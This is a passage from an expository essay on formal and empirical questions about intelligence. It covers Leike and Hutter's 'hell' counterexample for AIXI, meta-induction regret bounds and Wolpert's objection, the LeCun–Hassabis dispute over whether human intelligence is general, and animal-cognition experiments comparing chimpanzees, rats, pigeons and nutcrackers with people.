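Leike and Hutter's main example starts with any computable policy, such as always pressing the left button. They construct a reference machine that gives a very high weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but never gives any reward again once the agent departs from it. They call this second state "hell". They can set the weights so that the agent treats hell as about 99 per cent likely after any departure. Departing then has an expected value of less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so AIXI sticks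 to the policy whenever the policy's own expected reward is above 0.01. Experience never corrects the mistake, because while the agent follows the policy, the environment containing hell produces exactly the same observations as the ordinary mixture, so that environment's weight doesn't change.

If the task is to predict bits, with a reward for each correct one, and the policy gets only every third bit right, an AIXI built on this machine will also get only a third right forever. Random guessing would get about half right. An agent that cares only about its next reward avoids this problem because a threat about later rewards doesn't affect it.

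The machine does not have to be very different from an ordinary one. In this example, ordinary programs need only about seven extra bits to run on it, which would raise the limit on mistakes for Solomonoff induction by seven. The difference is that a predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, while an agent sees only the results of the actions it took. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy correctly, but it may never find out what rewards other policies would have brought.

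One remedy would be to require a natural reference machine. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring that the machine translate easily to and from some standard machine still leaves the standard machine to be chosen.

Another remedy is to make the agent explore. The mathematician Tor Lattimore designed a variant of AIXI that does this, and its average performance approaches the best possible from its current position in every computable environment, whichever machine it uses. Even an agent stuck in a trap where every action is equally bad meets this standard. The variant must also take actions that it calculates are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

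### Meta-induction and its bound on regret

Meta-induction starts from a list of actual methods instead of all possible ones. In each round, every method on the list makes a prediction, and the meta-inductive method uses these predictions to make its own before the outcome is known. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz developed this into a reply to David Hume's problem of how past experience can justify expectations about the future. The mathematics comes from machine learning research on prediction with expert advice.

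The simplest version copies whichever method has done best so far. This often works, but it can fail badly on a sequence chosen to defeat it. Suppose one method always predicts 0, the other always predicts 1, and each bit turns out to be the opposite of what the current leader predicts. The copier is wrong every time, while one of the two methods is right at least half the time. Sterkenburg explains in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* that any method that must commit to 0 or 1 has this problem.

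The solution is to allow forecasts between 0 and 1 and to predict a weighted average of what the methods on the list predict. If the forecast is 0.7 and the outcome is 1, that counts as 0.3 of an error. In the standard version, a method that has made L errors has a weight proportional to e^(−ηL), where η (eta) determines how quickly errors reduce the weight. Regret here is the number of errors the average has made beyond those of the best method on the list. After T rounds with N methods,

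regret ≤ √((T/2) ln N)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With ten methods and 10,000 rounds, the right-hand side is the square root of 5,000 × 2.303, which is about 107. The weighted average therefore makes at most 107 more errors than the best of the ten, or about 1 per cent of the rounds. In 100 rounds the limit is about 11 errors, which is 11 per cent. The table gives it for longer lists as well.

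| Methods on the list | 100 rounds | 10,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 (11%) | 107 (1.1%) | 1,073 (0.1%) |
| 1,000 | 19 (19%) | 186 (1.9%) | 1,858 (0.2%) |
| 1,000,000 | 26 (26%) | 263 (2.6%) | 2,628 (0.3%) |

Making the list a hundred thousand times longer multiplies the limit by only about two and a half. The number of rounds matters far more, and the guarantee is weak in a short contest.

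The bound assumes nothing about the sequence, which may be random, orderly or chosen by an enemy. It does have other conditions:

- The list is finite, and the method sees every prediction on it before making its own.
- Errors in each round lie between 0 and 1, and the error of an averaged forecast is never more than the average of the separate errors.
- Forecasts can take any value between 0 and 1. A method that must answer 0 or 1 can choose at random with the right probability, but the bound then applies to its expected number of errors, and only if the sequence does not react to the random choice.
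- The value of η suits the number of rounds. If nobody knows that number in advance, η has to fall as the rounds go by, and the limit is somewhat higher.

A version that Schurz has discussed at length gives weight only to methods that have done better than the meta-inductive method itself. Its guarantee is looser, allowing up to about 316 extra errors for ten methods over 10,000 rounds. The guarantee is much tighter for some other ways of scoring forecasts. If the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome, total regret never exceeds ln N for N methods, however many rounds there are. Solomonoff induction can be seen as this last version, with all programs as its methods and unequal starting weights.

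### Wolpert's objection and Schurz's reply

These results don't contradict the no-free-lunch theorems, by which every method does equally well when all sequences count equally. A two-round game shows this. Suppose the list contains the methods "always 0" and "always 1". The weighted method forecasts 0.5 in the first round, then gives three-quarters of the weight to whichever method was right.

| Sequence | Errors of "always 0" | Errors of "always 1" | Errors of the weighted method |
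|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 01 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 11 | 2 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

"Always 0", "always 1" and the weighted method all average one error. But either fixed method can make two more errors than the other, while the weighted method makes at most 0.75 more errors than the better of the two.

Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, accepts that the regret bounds are correct but denies that they justify meta-induction. The bounds compare methods head to head on each sequence. A method can do much worse than a rival on a few sequences and slightly better on many others, yet have the same average error. Bayesian decision theory usually ranks methods by expected error, and Wolpert argues that head-to-head results then provide no reason to prefer one method to another. He repeats his earlier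 point that, for any method, some weighting of the sequences favours its opposite. He also thinks the guarantees are weak when applied to real science, where researchers consider only a few theories at a time and seldom change them.

Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, replies, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald do, that Wolpert's averages still depend on equal weights. Under those weights, the sequences on which meta-induction outperforms inferior methods in the long run have a total probability of zero. But there are uncountably many of them, and Schurz says they are exactly the ones on which intelligent prediction has any chance. He admits that meta-induction suffers a small regret in the short run, but argues that in return it does well wherever some method on the list does well and avoids heavy losses elsewhere. The guarantee covers only methods whose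 predictions are accessible. If the opposite method is on the list, meta-induction will eventually do about as well.

Schurz makes the stronger case on whether the bound is meaningful, because it holds on each sequence separately and no choice of weights can weaken it. But Wolpert is right that it gives no reason to expect success. If all ten methods on a list are useless, the bound guarantees only that the weighted average will not be much worse than the best of them.

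### Rivals that are not on the list

Sterkenburg points out that Schurz's guarantee covers a fixed, finite list of methods, whereas people keep inventing new ones. The original bound doesn't cover a method invented in round 5,000, which nobody could have followed in the first 4,999. Sterkenburg argues that a full justification would need a guarantee that still holds when methods are added, and he considers this an important challenge to Schurz's proposal. Listing every possible method from the start would avoid the difficulty, but a list of all computable predictors brings back a mixture that no computer can run.

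Even with a fixed list of methods, the combined system has to run or consult all of them, so it uses more resources than any one method. It also needs to know how well each method would have done in every round. This is easy with weather forecasts, since they can all be checked against the same weather. It is harder with medical treatments, where doctors see only the result of the treatment they gave.

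Within these limits, a system of this kind is guaranteed to do nearly as well as any rival whose predictions it can access. It may still make 107 more errors than the best method on its list, so it isn't guaranteed to be the best. An AI model that passes chess positions to a chess engine similarly benefits from a specialist, but without the guarantee.

The system's guarantee doesn't cover programs outside its list. Ten programs and a rule for weighting them make up a single program, so the system also has a contrary sequence. Each bit in that sequence is the one to which the system gave the lower probability. The system makes at least 5,000 errors in 10,000 rounds on this sequence, and by the bound, even the best of the ten programs makes at least 4,893. A program outside the list that generates the same sequence gets every bit right.

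## The dispute over whether human intelligence is general

Writers on AI usually treat people as the standard example of general intelligence. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that this was a mistake. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that researchers use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and people's sense of being general is an illusion. He had already complained about the term in a Paris talk, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. His colleagues at Meta preferred "advanced machine intelligence", or AMI.

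Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kind of problems it learns from, as the no-free-lunch theorems suggest. But he called brains "extremely general", saying that in principle they could learn anything computable.

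The two men disagree less about today's machines. At Davos in January 2026, each said separately that large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence (Fortune, 2026). A month later, LeCun and three co-authors published a fuller version of his case (Goldfeder et al., 2026).

### Chess, echolocation and blind spots

Goldfeder and colleagues separate two things people mean when they call humans general. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do many different things, such as planning a journey, handling tools and thinking abstractly. The other is that people can specialise in any task, whether medicine, plumbing or chess. Goldfeder and colleagues think both claims are circular, because the people who make them measure generality by what humans do and then find that humans are general.

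Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. Writing a program that plays far better is no longer particularly hard, so they conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. LeCun's explanation is that a brain is too slow and has too little memory to explore the tree of possible moves. Bats and dolphins likewise use echolocation to do things that people cannot do well.

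These examples show that people do not outperform machines or other animals at every task, but not that people lack general intelligence, which comes in degrees and is compatible with losing at chess. The paper's judgement of Carlsen is also less objective than it suggests, because it depends on which players he is compared with. He is weak compared with today's engines, which may themselves be weak compared with later ones.

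Hassabis answered that it is amazing that people invented chess at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Deep Blue could not have invented a game. But people designed chess for other people to play, and building a 747 took many engineers drawing on a long accumulation of written knowledge. His examples are therefore better evidence of what human societies can do than of what one brain can do.

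Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that we feel that our intelligence is general because we cannot perceive our blind spots. That is a good reason to distrust the feeling, but it is not evidence that any particular blind spot exists. People have also discovered many of their own limits by measurement, such as being unable to hear a bat's calls.

### How many functions a brain can compute

LeCun has made a counting argument in interviews that is meant to show how large the blind spots are. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. Suppose that each is either on or off, and that a visual task, such as "is there a cat?", is a rule that assigns yes or no to every possible pattern of fibres. The number of such rules grows very quickly with the number of fibres.

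| Fibres | Possible patterns | Possible yes-or-no rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 10³⁰⁸ |
| 1,000,000 | a number with 301,030 digits | 2 multiplied by itself that many times |

Suppose that a brain has 100 trillion connections and that 32 bits are enough to describe each one. Describing the whole brain then takes 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits. There are at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) different brains of this size, so together they can compute at most that many of these rules. That exponent has 16 digits, while the exponent for the number of possible rules has 301,030 digits. LeCun concludes that humans are ridiculously specialised, and that they fail to notice because they cannot imagine tasks outside their comprehension.

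The arithmetic is right, but it applies to every finite system. A computer with a million times the brain's memory would raise the 16 digits to 22. A machine able to compute even half the rules would need almost as many bits as there are patterns, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If this makes people specialised, then every finite system is specialised to practically the same extent.

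The count also doesn't reflect which rules a system can compute. Almost all the rules in the last row are arbitrary lists of answers with no pattern, which nobody would want to compute. If one system could compute every rule that a person could describe in a page of text, and another could compute the same number of meaningless rules, the argument would imply that the two were equally specialised. The argument is a sound objection to the claim that people can do literally everything, but Hassabis had already conceded that no finite system can.

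### Turing machines and universal explainers

Hassabis's argument relies on the Turing machine, an idealised computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. It reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to fixed rules, and a universal Turing machine can run any program written on its tape. Hassabis says that the human brain and AI foundation models are approximate Turing machines, and that such a system can learn anything computable "given enough time and memory (and data)". Goldfeder and colleagues report that Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

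They doubt that brains are even approximately universal, and reply that universality would not matter anyway, since people have finite memory, time and attention. Chess shows how much those limits matter. A patient person with enough paper could carry out a chess engine's program by hand and would then play exactly as well as the engine. But if the engine needed ten billion elementary operations to choose a move and the person managed one a second, each move would take about 317 years. An old laptop is universal in the same sense, given enough storage, so universality does not rank a person above a laptop, just as the counting argument does not rank a person below one.

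A universal machine can run any program it is given, but by Putnam's argument no computable learner can work out every computable pattern from examples. If brains are Turing machines, as Hassabis says, this limit applies to them too. His claim is therefore true of a student who is given the program, but too strong for one who must discover it.

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be explained. Some minds might think faster or remember more, but people can make up the difference with computers, as they already do with pencil and paper. On this view, no alien or machine could have an explanation that people could never understand.

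If Deutsch is right, people can understand anything that can be explained, given unlimited time. That would rule out one kind of characteristic weakness. But understanding something does not always make a person able to do it. A person who understands echolocation perfectly still cannot catch a moth in the dark without instruments. People could also be much slower than machines. A scientist might need forty years of study to follow a theory that a machine developed in an afternoon. Deutsch's claim is hard to test, because a person who came across something beyond human understanding might mistake it for a problem that nobody had solved yet. People have explained many things that once seemed hopeless, which is encouraging, but the record of science contains only the successes so far.

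### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want AI researchers to replace general intelligence with a different goal. They say a good goal must be achievable and consistent, and researchers must be able to measure progress towards it. They reject Legg and Hutter's definition as unachievable with finite resources. They reject one of Hassabis's definitions, a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", as inconsistent because it limits a supposedly general system to human tasks. They also reject OpenAI's definition, which is based on outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, because testers would need an ever-growing list of tasks.

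Their alternative is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and to adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. Its measure is how fast a system acquires new skills. This fits LeCun's later remarks. In May 2026, The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reported that he had cited a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget, in which intelligence is "what you do when you don't know".

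The emphasis on learning is practical because a system can spend its resources on a task when it comes up, without having every skill ready at once. According to the paper, such a system would probably consist of many specialised parts and learn largely from unlabelled data and from internal models of how the world works.

But the goal is ambitious. A system that could learn to beat people at every task they can do would, after training, outperform them at all of those tasks. In this respect the goal is more demanding than the Hassabis definition that the paper rejects, which requires only matching people at most things. The measure also needs more detail. Suppose one system learns bookkeeping in a day and reaches the standard of an average bookkeeper, while another takes a week and surpasses the best. Which one adapts faster depends on the standard they are required to reach. The ranking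 also depends on which tasks count as useful, and the paper leaves others to define utility.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree with LeCun that every mind has blind spots, but they keep the idea of general intelligence, as long as nobody tries to measure it on a single scale. They imagine someone who lists all the kinds of task, weights them and calculates that a system has an intelligence of 3.56. Another equally plausible calculation would give a very different number.

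Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue against the picture of AI climbing from narrow skill through human level to superintelligence. The philosopher Susan Schneider had already objected that AI systems might never pass through a humanlike stage. Her examples of "savant systems" were chatbots such as ChatGPT and Llama 2 that far exceeded people in some ways but made mistakes in counting. Her objection still allows for an overall level of intelligence that a machine might reach by an unusual route. Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and doubt that this overall level is well defined.

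Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human thinking "familiar intelligence" and machine thinking "strange intelligence". Strange systems will combine superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make, sometimes within one field. When image classifiers mislabelled subtly altered photographs, some critics concluded that the programs had learned no real concepts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer the explanation of Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found in 2019 that classifiers respond consistently to features of the pictures that people cannot see. On this account, the programs are responding reasonably but using an unfamiliar method.

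They argue that neither a bizarre failure nor a success on a single task settles whether a system has general intelligence. Language models have scored above the human average on IQ tests, but IQ may not predict other abilities in machines, even if it does in people. This caution is sensible, but an error can be dangerous even when it can be explained, as when a car consistently misreads a defaced stop sign.

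Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that people will probably keep some advantages over machines as long as the two are built differently. That does not follow from the rest of their argument. The existence of many kinds of task does not rule out a machine that scores higher than people on all of them. A different design does not guarantee that each side keeps an advantage either. A pocket calculator works nothing like a brain, yet nobody has found a type of multiplication that people do better.

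### Whether ability carries over from one field to another

In 2014 the researcher Stuart Armstrong raised a different doubt in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*. He wondered whether a generalist might be hopeless beside a specialist, though people worried about AI tended to assume that a good way to master any field is to build a general intelligence and let it specialise. He pointed out that machines had won at chess and at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* without general intelligence, and that human mental abilities are correlated without being general.

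His model has three abilities, each scored from 0 to 100, and a system's power is the product of the three scores. He supposes the first three systems in this table are equally hard to build. The last two rows show what might happen if somebody combined a social specialist with a spatial one.

| System | Social | Spatial | Scientific | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
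| Good at two things | 20 | 20 | 5 | 2,000 |
| Specialist | 100 | 5 | 5 | 2,500 |
| Two specialists, badly joined | 21 | 21 | 5 | 2,205 |
| Two specialists, perfectly joined | 100 | 100 | 5 | 50,000 |

Multiplying the scores penalises any very low one, but the specialist still wins. Armstrong uses the badly joined pair to show what could happen if different abilities interfere with one another. The perfectly joined pair is 20 times as powerful as the specialist, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on how well abilities combine. The model includes no evidence on that point, and Armstrong offered it only as an example of what could be true. He remained convinced that general intelligence was possible.

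Wei Dai, a computer scientist who commented on the essay, objected that people specialise in hundreds or thousands of fields, such as chemical engineering, although evolution has not had time to produce specialists in any of them. This would need another explanation if general ability did not carry over between fields. Armstrong suggested that a little understanding and planning can achieve a lot, and that people build on what earlier generations learned. His reply explains how modest abilities could produce chemical engineering, but it relies on the same abilities being useful in very different fields. His evidence from machines is also dated, since a single language model can now translate, write programs and prove theorems.

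Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to be disastrous if anyone builds it, think the concept of general intelligence is usable without an exact definition. They explain why in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A falcon would drown in the sea and a sperm whale cannot fly, but people have designed machines that let them fly faster than falcons and dive deeper than sperm whales, though their ancestors did not evolve to do either. Similarly, a variant of the first algorithm to master Go also broke records in chess and excelled at Atari video games, while the chess computer Deep Blue could not play draughts. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that human intelligence is not universal, and that nobody has a mature theory of what makes one mind more general than another.

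They suggest judging generality by how much a system can learn, and compare two people who have moved to a new town. Alice memorises the routes to her office and the shops. Beth studies a map, which takes her longer and may leave her slower on Alice's routes, but she can drive anywhere, avoid traffic or even help plan another town's streets.

We can tell that Beth's knowledge is more general, or that people are more general than fruit flies, without a formal definition, because almost any reasonable list of tasks would give the same answer. The lack of a definition matters more when each system does many things well that the other does badly, as with people and current AI models. It also matters for the claim that a machine will beat people at everything, because Beth is the better driver on most lists of journeys, but Alice may still get to her office first.

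## Experiments that compare animals with people

LeCun's example of echolocation shows only that people lack a bat's ears. An animal that outperformed people at memory or reasoning would be better evidence that human thinking has characteristic weaknesses. Psychologists have reported several such animals, and the most famous is a chimpanzee called Ayumu.

### Ayumu and the hidden numerals

Ayumu's mother, Ai, was the first chimpanzee to label groups of objects with the right Arabic numeral. In 2004, when Ayumu was four, researchers at Kyoto University began teaching him, Ai and two other mother-and-child pairs to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. About a year later the chimpanzees began a harder version in which white squares covered the remaining numerals as soon as they touched the first one. All six mastered it, and the three young ones generally did better than their mothers.

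Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007), in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, then compared Ayumu and Ai with nine university students. When the player touched a white circle, five numerals, such as 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, appeared in scattered places on the screen. After 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds, white squares replaced the numerals, and the player had to touch the squares in ascending order of the numerals they had replaced. Guessing would succeed once in 120 attempts on average. At 210 milliseconds, about the time one eye movement takes, the player had to take in the whole screen at a glance.

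At 650 milliseconds there was no clear difference between Ayumu and the students. The students' accuracy fell as the time got shorter, while Ayumu's hardly changed. According to Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, he was right about 79 per cent of the time at 210 milliseconds, and none of the students came close. Ai did worse than the average student throughout. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have a better working memory for numerals (the ability to hold them in mind for a short time while using them) than human adults. They compared this ability to eidetic imagery, an almost photographic memory for scenes that some children have and tend to lose as they grow up.

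Their conclusion was about young chimpanzees in general. All three young animals had responded faster than people when the squares appeared only after the first touch, but only Ayumu took the timed test. He had also had far more practice than the students. After long training on the easier versions, he did ten sessions of 50 trials, while each student did one session and had never seen the task before. When Silberberg and Kearns let two people practise, their accuracy matched Ayumu's. Cook and Wilson (2010) trained two students on five digits shown for 650 milliseconds, for 15,000 trials over fifteen weeks. In the last 200 trials, one student got every trial right and the other got 98 per cent. Read, Manrique and Walker (2022), in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, report that people trained in this way scored 90 per cent against Ayumu's 80.

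In Ayumu's favour, his scores were as steady in the first session of the new test as in later ones, so he did not need those ten sessions to learn it. But he had already practised remembering numerals behind white squares, which is most of what the test requires. In *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, the economist Jason Collins retracted his earlier post "Chimps 1, Humans 0" and quoted Cook and Wilson's complaint in *Science* that a "basic methodological error" had not stopped the claim from spreading.

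People may not yet have matched one of the chimpanzee Ayumu's memory results. Read and colleagues mention a later report that he recalled eight numerals, shown for 210 milliseconds, with 80 per cent accuracy. Cook and Wilson's students trained on only five numerals, so their 90 per cent accuracy does not show that people can match him on eight.

### How much a chimpanzee can keep in mind

Practice matters less in a task that hardly needs teaching. In 2019, Christoph Völter and colleagues put food in several closed boxes and let chimpanzees open them one at a time. Reopening an empty box wasted a turn, so it helped to remember which ones they had tried. According to the Science Focus article *Chimps' working memory "similar to seven-year-old children"*, the researchers hid the boxes for 15 seconds after each choice. In one version the boxes looked different but the researchers shuffled them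 after every choice, so only appearance helped. In another the boxes looked alike and stayed in place, so only position helped. In a third they looked different and stayed in place. A chimpanzee that did well several times in a row got another box, up to six.

According to SEED Lab's *New study on chimpanzee working memory*, Völter said that the chimpanzees performed like seven-year-old children in a task that "does not rely on extensive training". The children had been tested in an earlier experiment with six boxes. Read and colleagues object that this compared the best chimpanzees with average children. They redid the comparison with all the chimpanzees, estimating how those that never reached six boxes would have scored with six. The scores are the average number of boxes opened before the first mistake.

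| Clues available | Chimpanzees that reached six boxes | Seven-year-olds | All chimpanzees, as estimated by Read and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance only | 5.67 (one animal, Kofi) | 4.0 | 3.36 (without Kofi) |
| Appearance and position | 5.62 (six animals) | 5.3 | 5.50 |

Read and colleagues match the chimpanzees' average of 3.36 to children just under four. They left Kofi out as an outlier, but including him raises the average only to about 3.6, still below the seven-year-olds. The age match is less certain. On the version with appearance only, children's scores fell between the ages of three and a half and five and then rose, so the same score can fit two ages. With both clues, children did no better at seven than at five, so the chimpanzees could be compared with either age.

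Most of the chimpanzees also searched in a habitual order. When the boxes stayed in place, they chose one of the two end boxes first in 114 of 147 trials, and usually chose the box at the other end second. This habit covers two boxes with almost nothing to remember, so the score partly reflects orderly searching rather than memory.

Read and colleagues estimate that chimpanzees can hold two items in working memory, give or take one, compared with seven for human adults. Some of their evidence is weak. In an earlier test, a chimpanzee named Ai put five numerals in order in 13 of 20 trials. She touched the first while it was visible, and the last was the only square left, so she had to remember three positions. An animal that remembered only two would have to guess between the last two squares and would be right half the time. It would have about a one in eight chance of getting 13 or more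 trials right, so Read and colleagues conclude that Ai's memory held two. But 13 out of 20 is also consistent with any true success rate between about 43 and 82 per cent, so Ai may usually have remembered all three.

Read and colleagues also argue from an experiment in which gorillas and orangutans had to choose a stick to reach a grape. When the apes could see everything and both sticks were long enough, they chose at random. When researchers showed them the grape and then each stick in turn, hiding each stick before the next step, the apes preferred the longer one even if the shorter would have reached. Read and colleagues infer that apes remembering two sticks could not also remember the distance to the grape. But choosing the longer stick had no disadvantage, so an ape that was only a little unsure of the distance would make the same choice.

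The figure of seven for people also depends on letting them use tricks such as silently repeating or grouping the items. When experimenters prevent these, the usual estimate for adults is about four. The gap between two and four is smaller, although Read and colleagues argue that it is real.

### Rats, pigeons and nutcrackers

In a 2014 experiment, Ben Vermaercke and colleagues trained 16 rats and 24 people to tell target patterns of light and dark stripes from other patterns. *Rats outperformed humans on this learning task* (Jarrett, 2014) describes two versions. In one, the targets differed from the other patterns in either stripe spacing or stripe angle, so a simple rule such as "choose the steeper stripes" would work. In the other, they differed in both at once, and no simple rule was enough. Rats and people did about equally well on new patterns in the first version. In the second, the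 rats did as well as before, but the people did worse.

The proposed explanation is that people look for a rule even when there isn't a useful one, while rats choose whatever looks most like the targets they have seen. Another experiment supports the claim about people. Maes and colleagues (2015), in *Feature- versus rule-based generalization in rats, pigeons and humans*, trained all three species on problems such as one where a light or a tone alone means food, but both together mean none. Someone who learns the rule that a pair means the opposite of its parts can apply it to new signals. Most of the people did this, but every rat and pigeon judged new combinations by the features they shared with old ones. The difference may be less absolute than this, since *Abstract rule learning promotes cognitive flexibility in complex environments across species* (2025) reports that rats, like people,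 find rules by trying one hypothesis after another.

In the stripes experiment, rats and people had different practice and different rewards. A rat that chose correctly found a platform to climb onto in a pool of water, while a person saw a green triangle. The students may have cared less, but this cannot easily explain why they did worse in only one version, so I think the result suggests a real but narrow human weakness. Rats do not have a general advantage in sorting pictures. In *A computationally informed comparison between the strategies of rodents and humans* (2023), people recognised objects in altered positions, sizes and lighting 94 per cent of the time and rats 62 per cent. In *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* (2022), people were better on average at navigating 25 mazes, although rats did better in three of them.

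The claim about pigeons concerns the Monty Hall problem, in which a prize is behind one of three doors. The player picks a door, the host opens another that he knows is empty, and the player can then keep the first choice or switch. The first choice is right one time in three, so switching wins two times in three, but most people keep their first choice.

Herbranson and Schroeder (2010), in *Are Birds Smarter Than Mathematicians*, tested pigeons on a version of the Monty Hall problem with three lit keys. The bird pecked one key, one of the other two went dark, and the bird then pecked either the same key or the other lit one for a chance of grain. Students played a similar game for points, with few instructions and no story about doors. According to AnimalWise's *Improbable Pigeons*, the students had 200 tries over a month and went from switching half the time to switching two-thirds of the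 time. The pigeons ended up switching practically always. Switching on two-thirds of the trials wins about 56 per cent of them, while always switching wins 67 per cent, so the students missed about one win in every nine tries.

The finding that pigeons outperform people at the Monty Hall dilemma has not held up well. Other researchers found that pigeons learned to switch only slightly more often than people. Mazur and Kahlbaugh (2012), in *Choice behavior of pigeons (Columba livia), college students, and preschool children*, found that college students began to switch on most trials much sooner than pigeons did. They think the main difficulty is noticing from experience that one choice wins twice as often as the other. National Geographic's *Pigeons outperform humans at the Monty Hall Dilemma* suggests that pigeons succeed because they don't overthink, and notes that 13- and 14-year-olds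 do better at the puzzle than university students. But Saenen, Heyvaert and colleagues (2018), in *Why Humans Fail in Solving the Monty Hall Dilemma*, found reasons for people to go wrong at every stage of the puzzle, any one of which is enough to make them fail.

The comparison also depends on the rules, because the pigeons and students had to find the better choice by trial and error. Someone who has had the Monty Hall puzzle explained will switch on the first try and will know what to do with a hundred doors. Whether giving an explanation is fair depends on whether the experiment is meant to test learning from rewards or the ability to win the prize.

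Clark's nutcracker, a relative of the crow from the mountains of western North America, buries tens of thousands of pine seeds in small stores each autumn and lives on them through winter and spring. In laboratory tests, nutcrackers remember the position of a spot on a screen better than related birds that depend less on stored food, but they are no better at remembering its colour. This fits Burkart and colleagues' account of how natural selection can improve one kind of memory without making an animal cleverer in other ways.

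A nutcracker chooses its own hiding places, knows the landscape and practises every year of its life. A fair contest would need people who had spent several autumns burying seeds and who went hungry if they forgot them. It would also need a rule on whether people could take notes. A person with a map and a pencil could probably find the seeds, and a person relying on memory would probably find very few, though both are guesses. Of the four animals in these claims, the nutcracker seems the most likely to keep an advantage in memory over people who have practised but are not allowed to write anything down.

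### Better senses and better thinking

Some animals outperform people because more information reaches their brains. Airports use dogs for their sense of smell, and Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues (2020) note in *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* that elephants can tell smells apart at least as well as dogs can. An experimenter can sometimes separate this advantage from an advantage in processing information by giving people the missing information in a form they can use. If a device turns a bat's echoes into sounds that people can hear, and people still can't find the moth after long practice, the bat must also be better at working out positions from echoes.

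The line between sensing and thinking isn't always clear. Echolocation depends on the parts of a bat's brain that process sound as much as on its ears, and the bat has to calculate where a moth is from the delay of an echo. In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) say the clearest specialisations among species such as bats, possums and primates are in the brain areas that handle sensation and movement. They think the differences between humans and apes are much less profound.

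Ayumu is also a borderline case. Read and colleagues think his score did not measure working memory at all. People, and perhaps chimpanzees, keep a fading trace of a picture for a fraction of a second after it disappears, and the white squares may not have erased that trace. If Ayumu was reading the numerals from the trace, his advantage over beginners was closer to eyesight than to memory.

If we compare only thinking, and not every possible task, we can leave out the bat's ears, but we then have to decide how much of its brain to leave out too.

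### Whether abilities go together

If animals' abilities rose and fell together, one species could be ahead of another in everything at once. Psychologists have studied this pattern most closely in people. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even ones that seem to have little in common, such as defining words and mentally rotating shapes. Charles Spearman described this correlation, known as the positive manifold, in 1904 and explained it by a single general factor, which he called *g*. AI models' scores on different tests also correlate.

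The correlations between abilities are moderate, so many people have a large vocabulary and a poor sense of direction. The correlations don't prove that there is a single cause. The same pattern would appear if each ability helped the others to develop, as reading improves vocabulary and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier.

Mice that learn one laboratory task quickly tend to learn others quickly. Primate species that researchers see using tools more often also tend to invent new behaviour and copy it from one another more often. Burkart and colleagues, who reviewed this evidence, thought it was consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, but said that researchers still had to check whether the statistical factor measured intelligence. A bold mouse, for example, might do well in every maze because it explores while a timid one hides.

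Critics think that the correlations are too weak to support much. Poirier and colleagues, who pooled 555 correlations from studies of animals in 2020, found an average of only about 0.19, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. Studies often report instead how much of the difference between individuals a general factor accounts for, which can sound more impressive. If every pair among *n* tests has the same correlation *r*, the factor's share is

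(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

For five tests the shares are as follows.

| Correlation between tests | Share of the general factor |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 0.19 | 35% |
| 0.4 | 52% |

A general factor that accounts for a third of the differences between mice may mean very little, because five unrelated tests would produce a factor that accounts for a fifth.

Even a strong positive manifold within a species would not explain the differences between species. People with long arms tend to have long legs, but this doesn't explain why gibbons, which are much smaller than people, have such long arms. Cantlon and Piantadosi make the same distinction and say their theory isn't about differences between individuals.

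### One general capacity or separate bundles of skills

Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that people differ from other primates mainly in how much information their brains can store and pass between systems in a given time. Evolution increased this capacity by adding neurons to the cortex, which improved memory, learning, attention and reasoning together. They argue against what they call "silver bullet" theories, in which a single special ability, such as grammar or understanding other minds, made people human, because each of those theories explains one skill and leaves out the rest.

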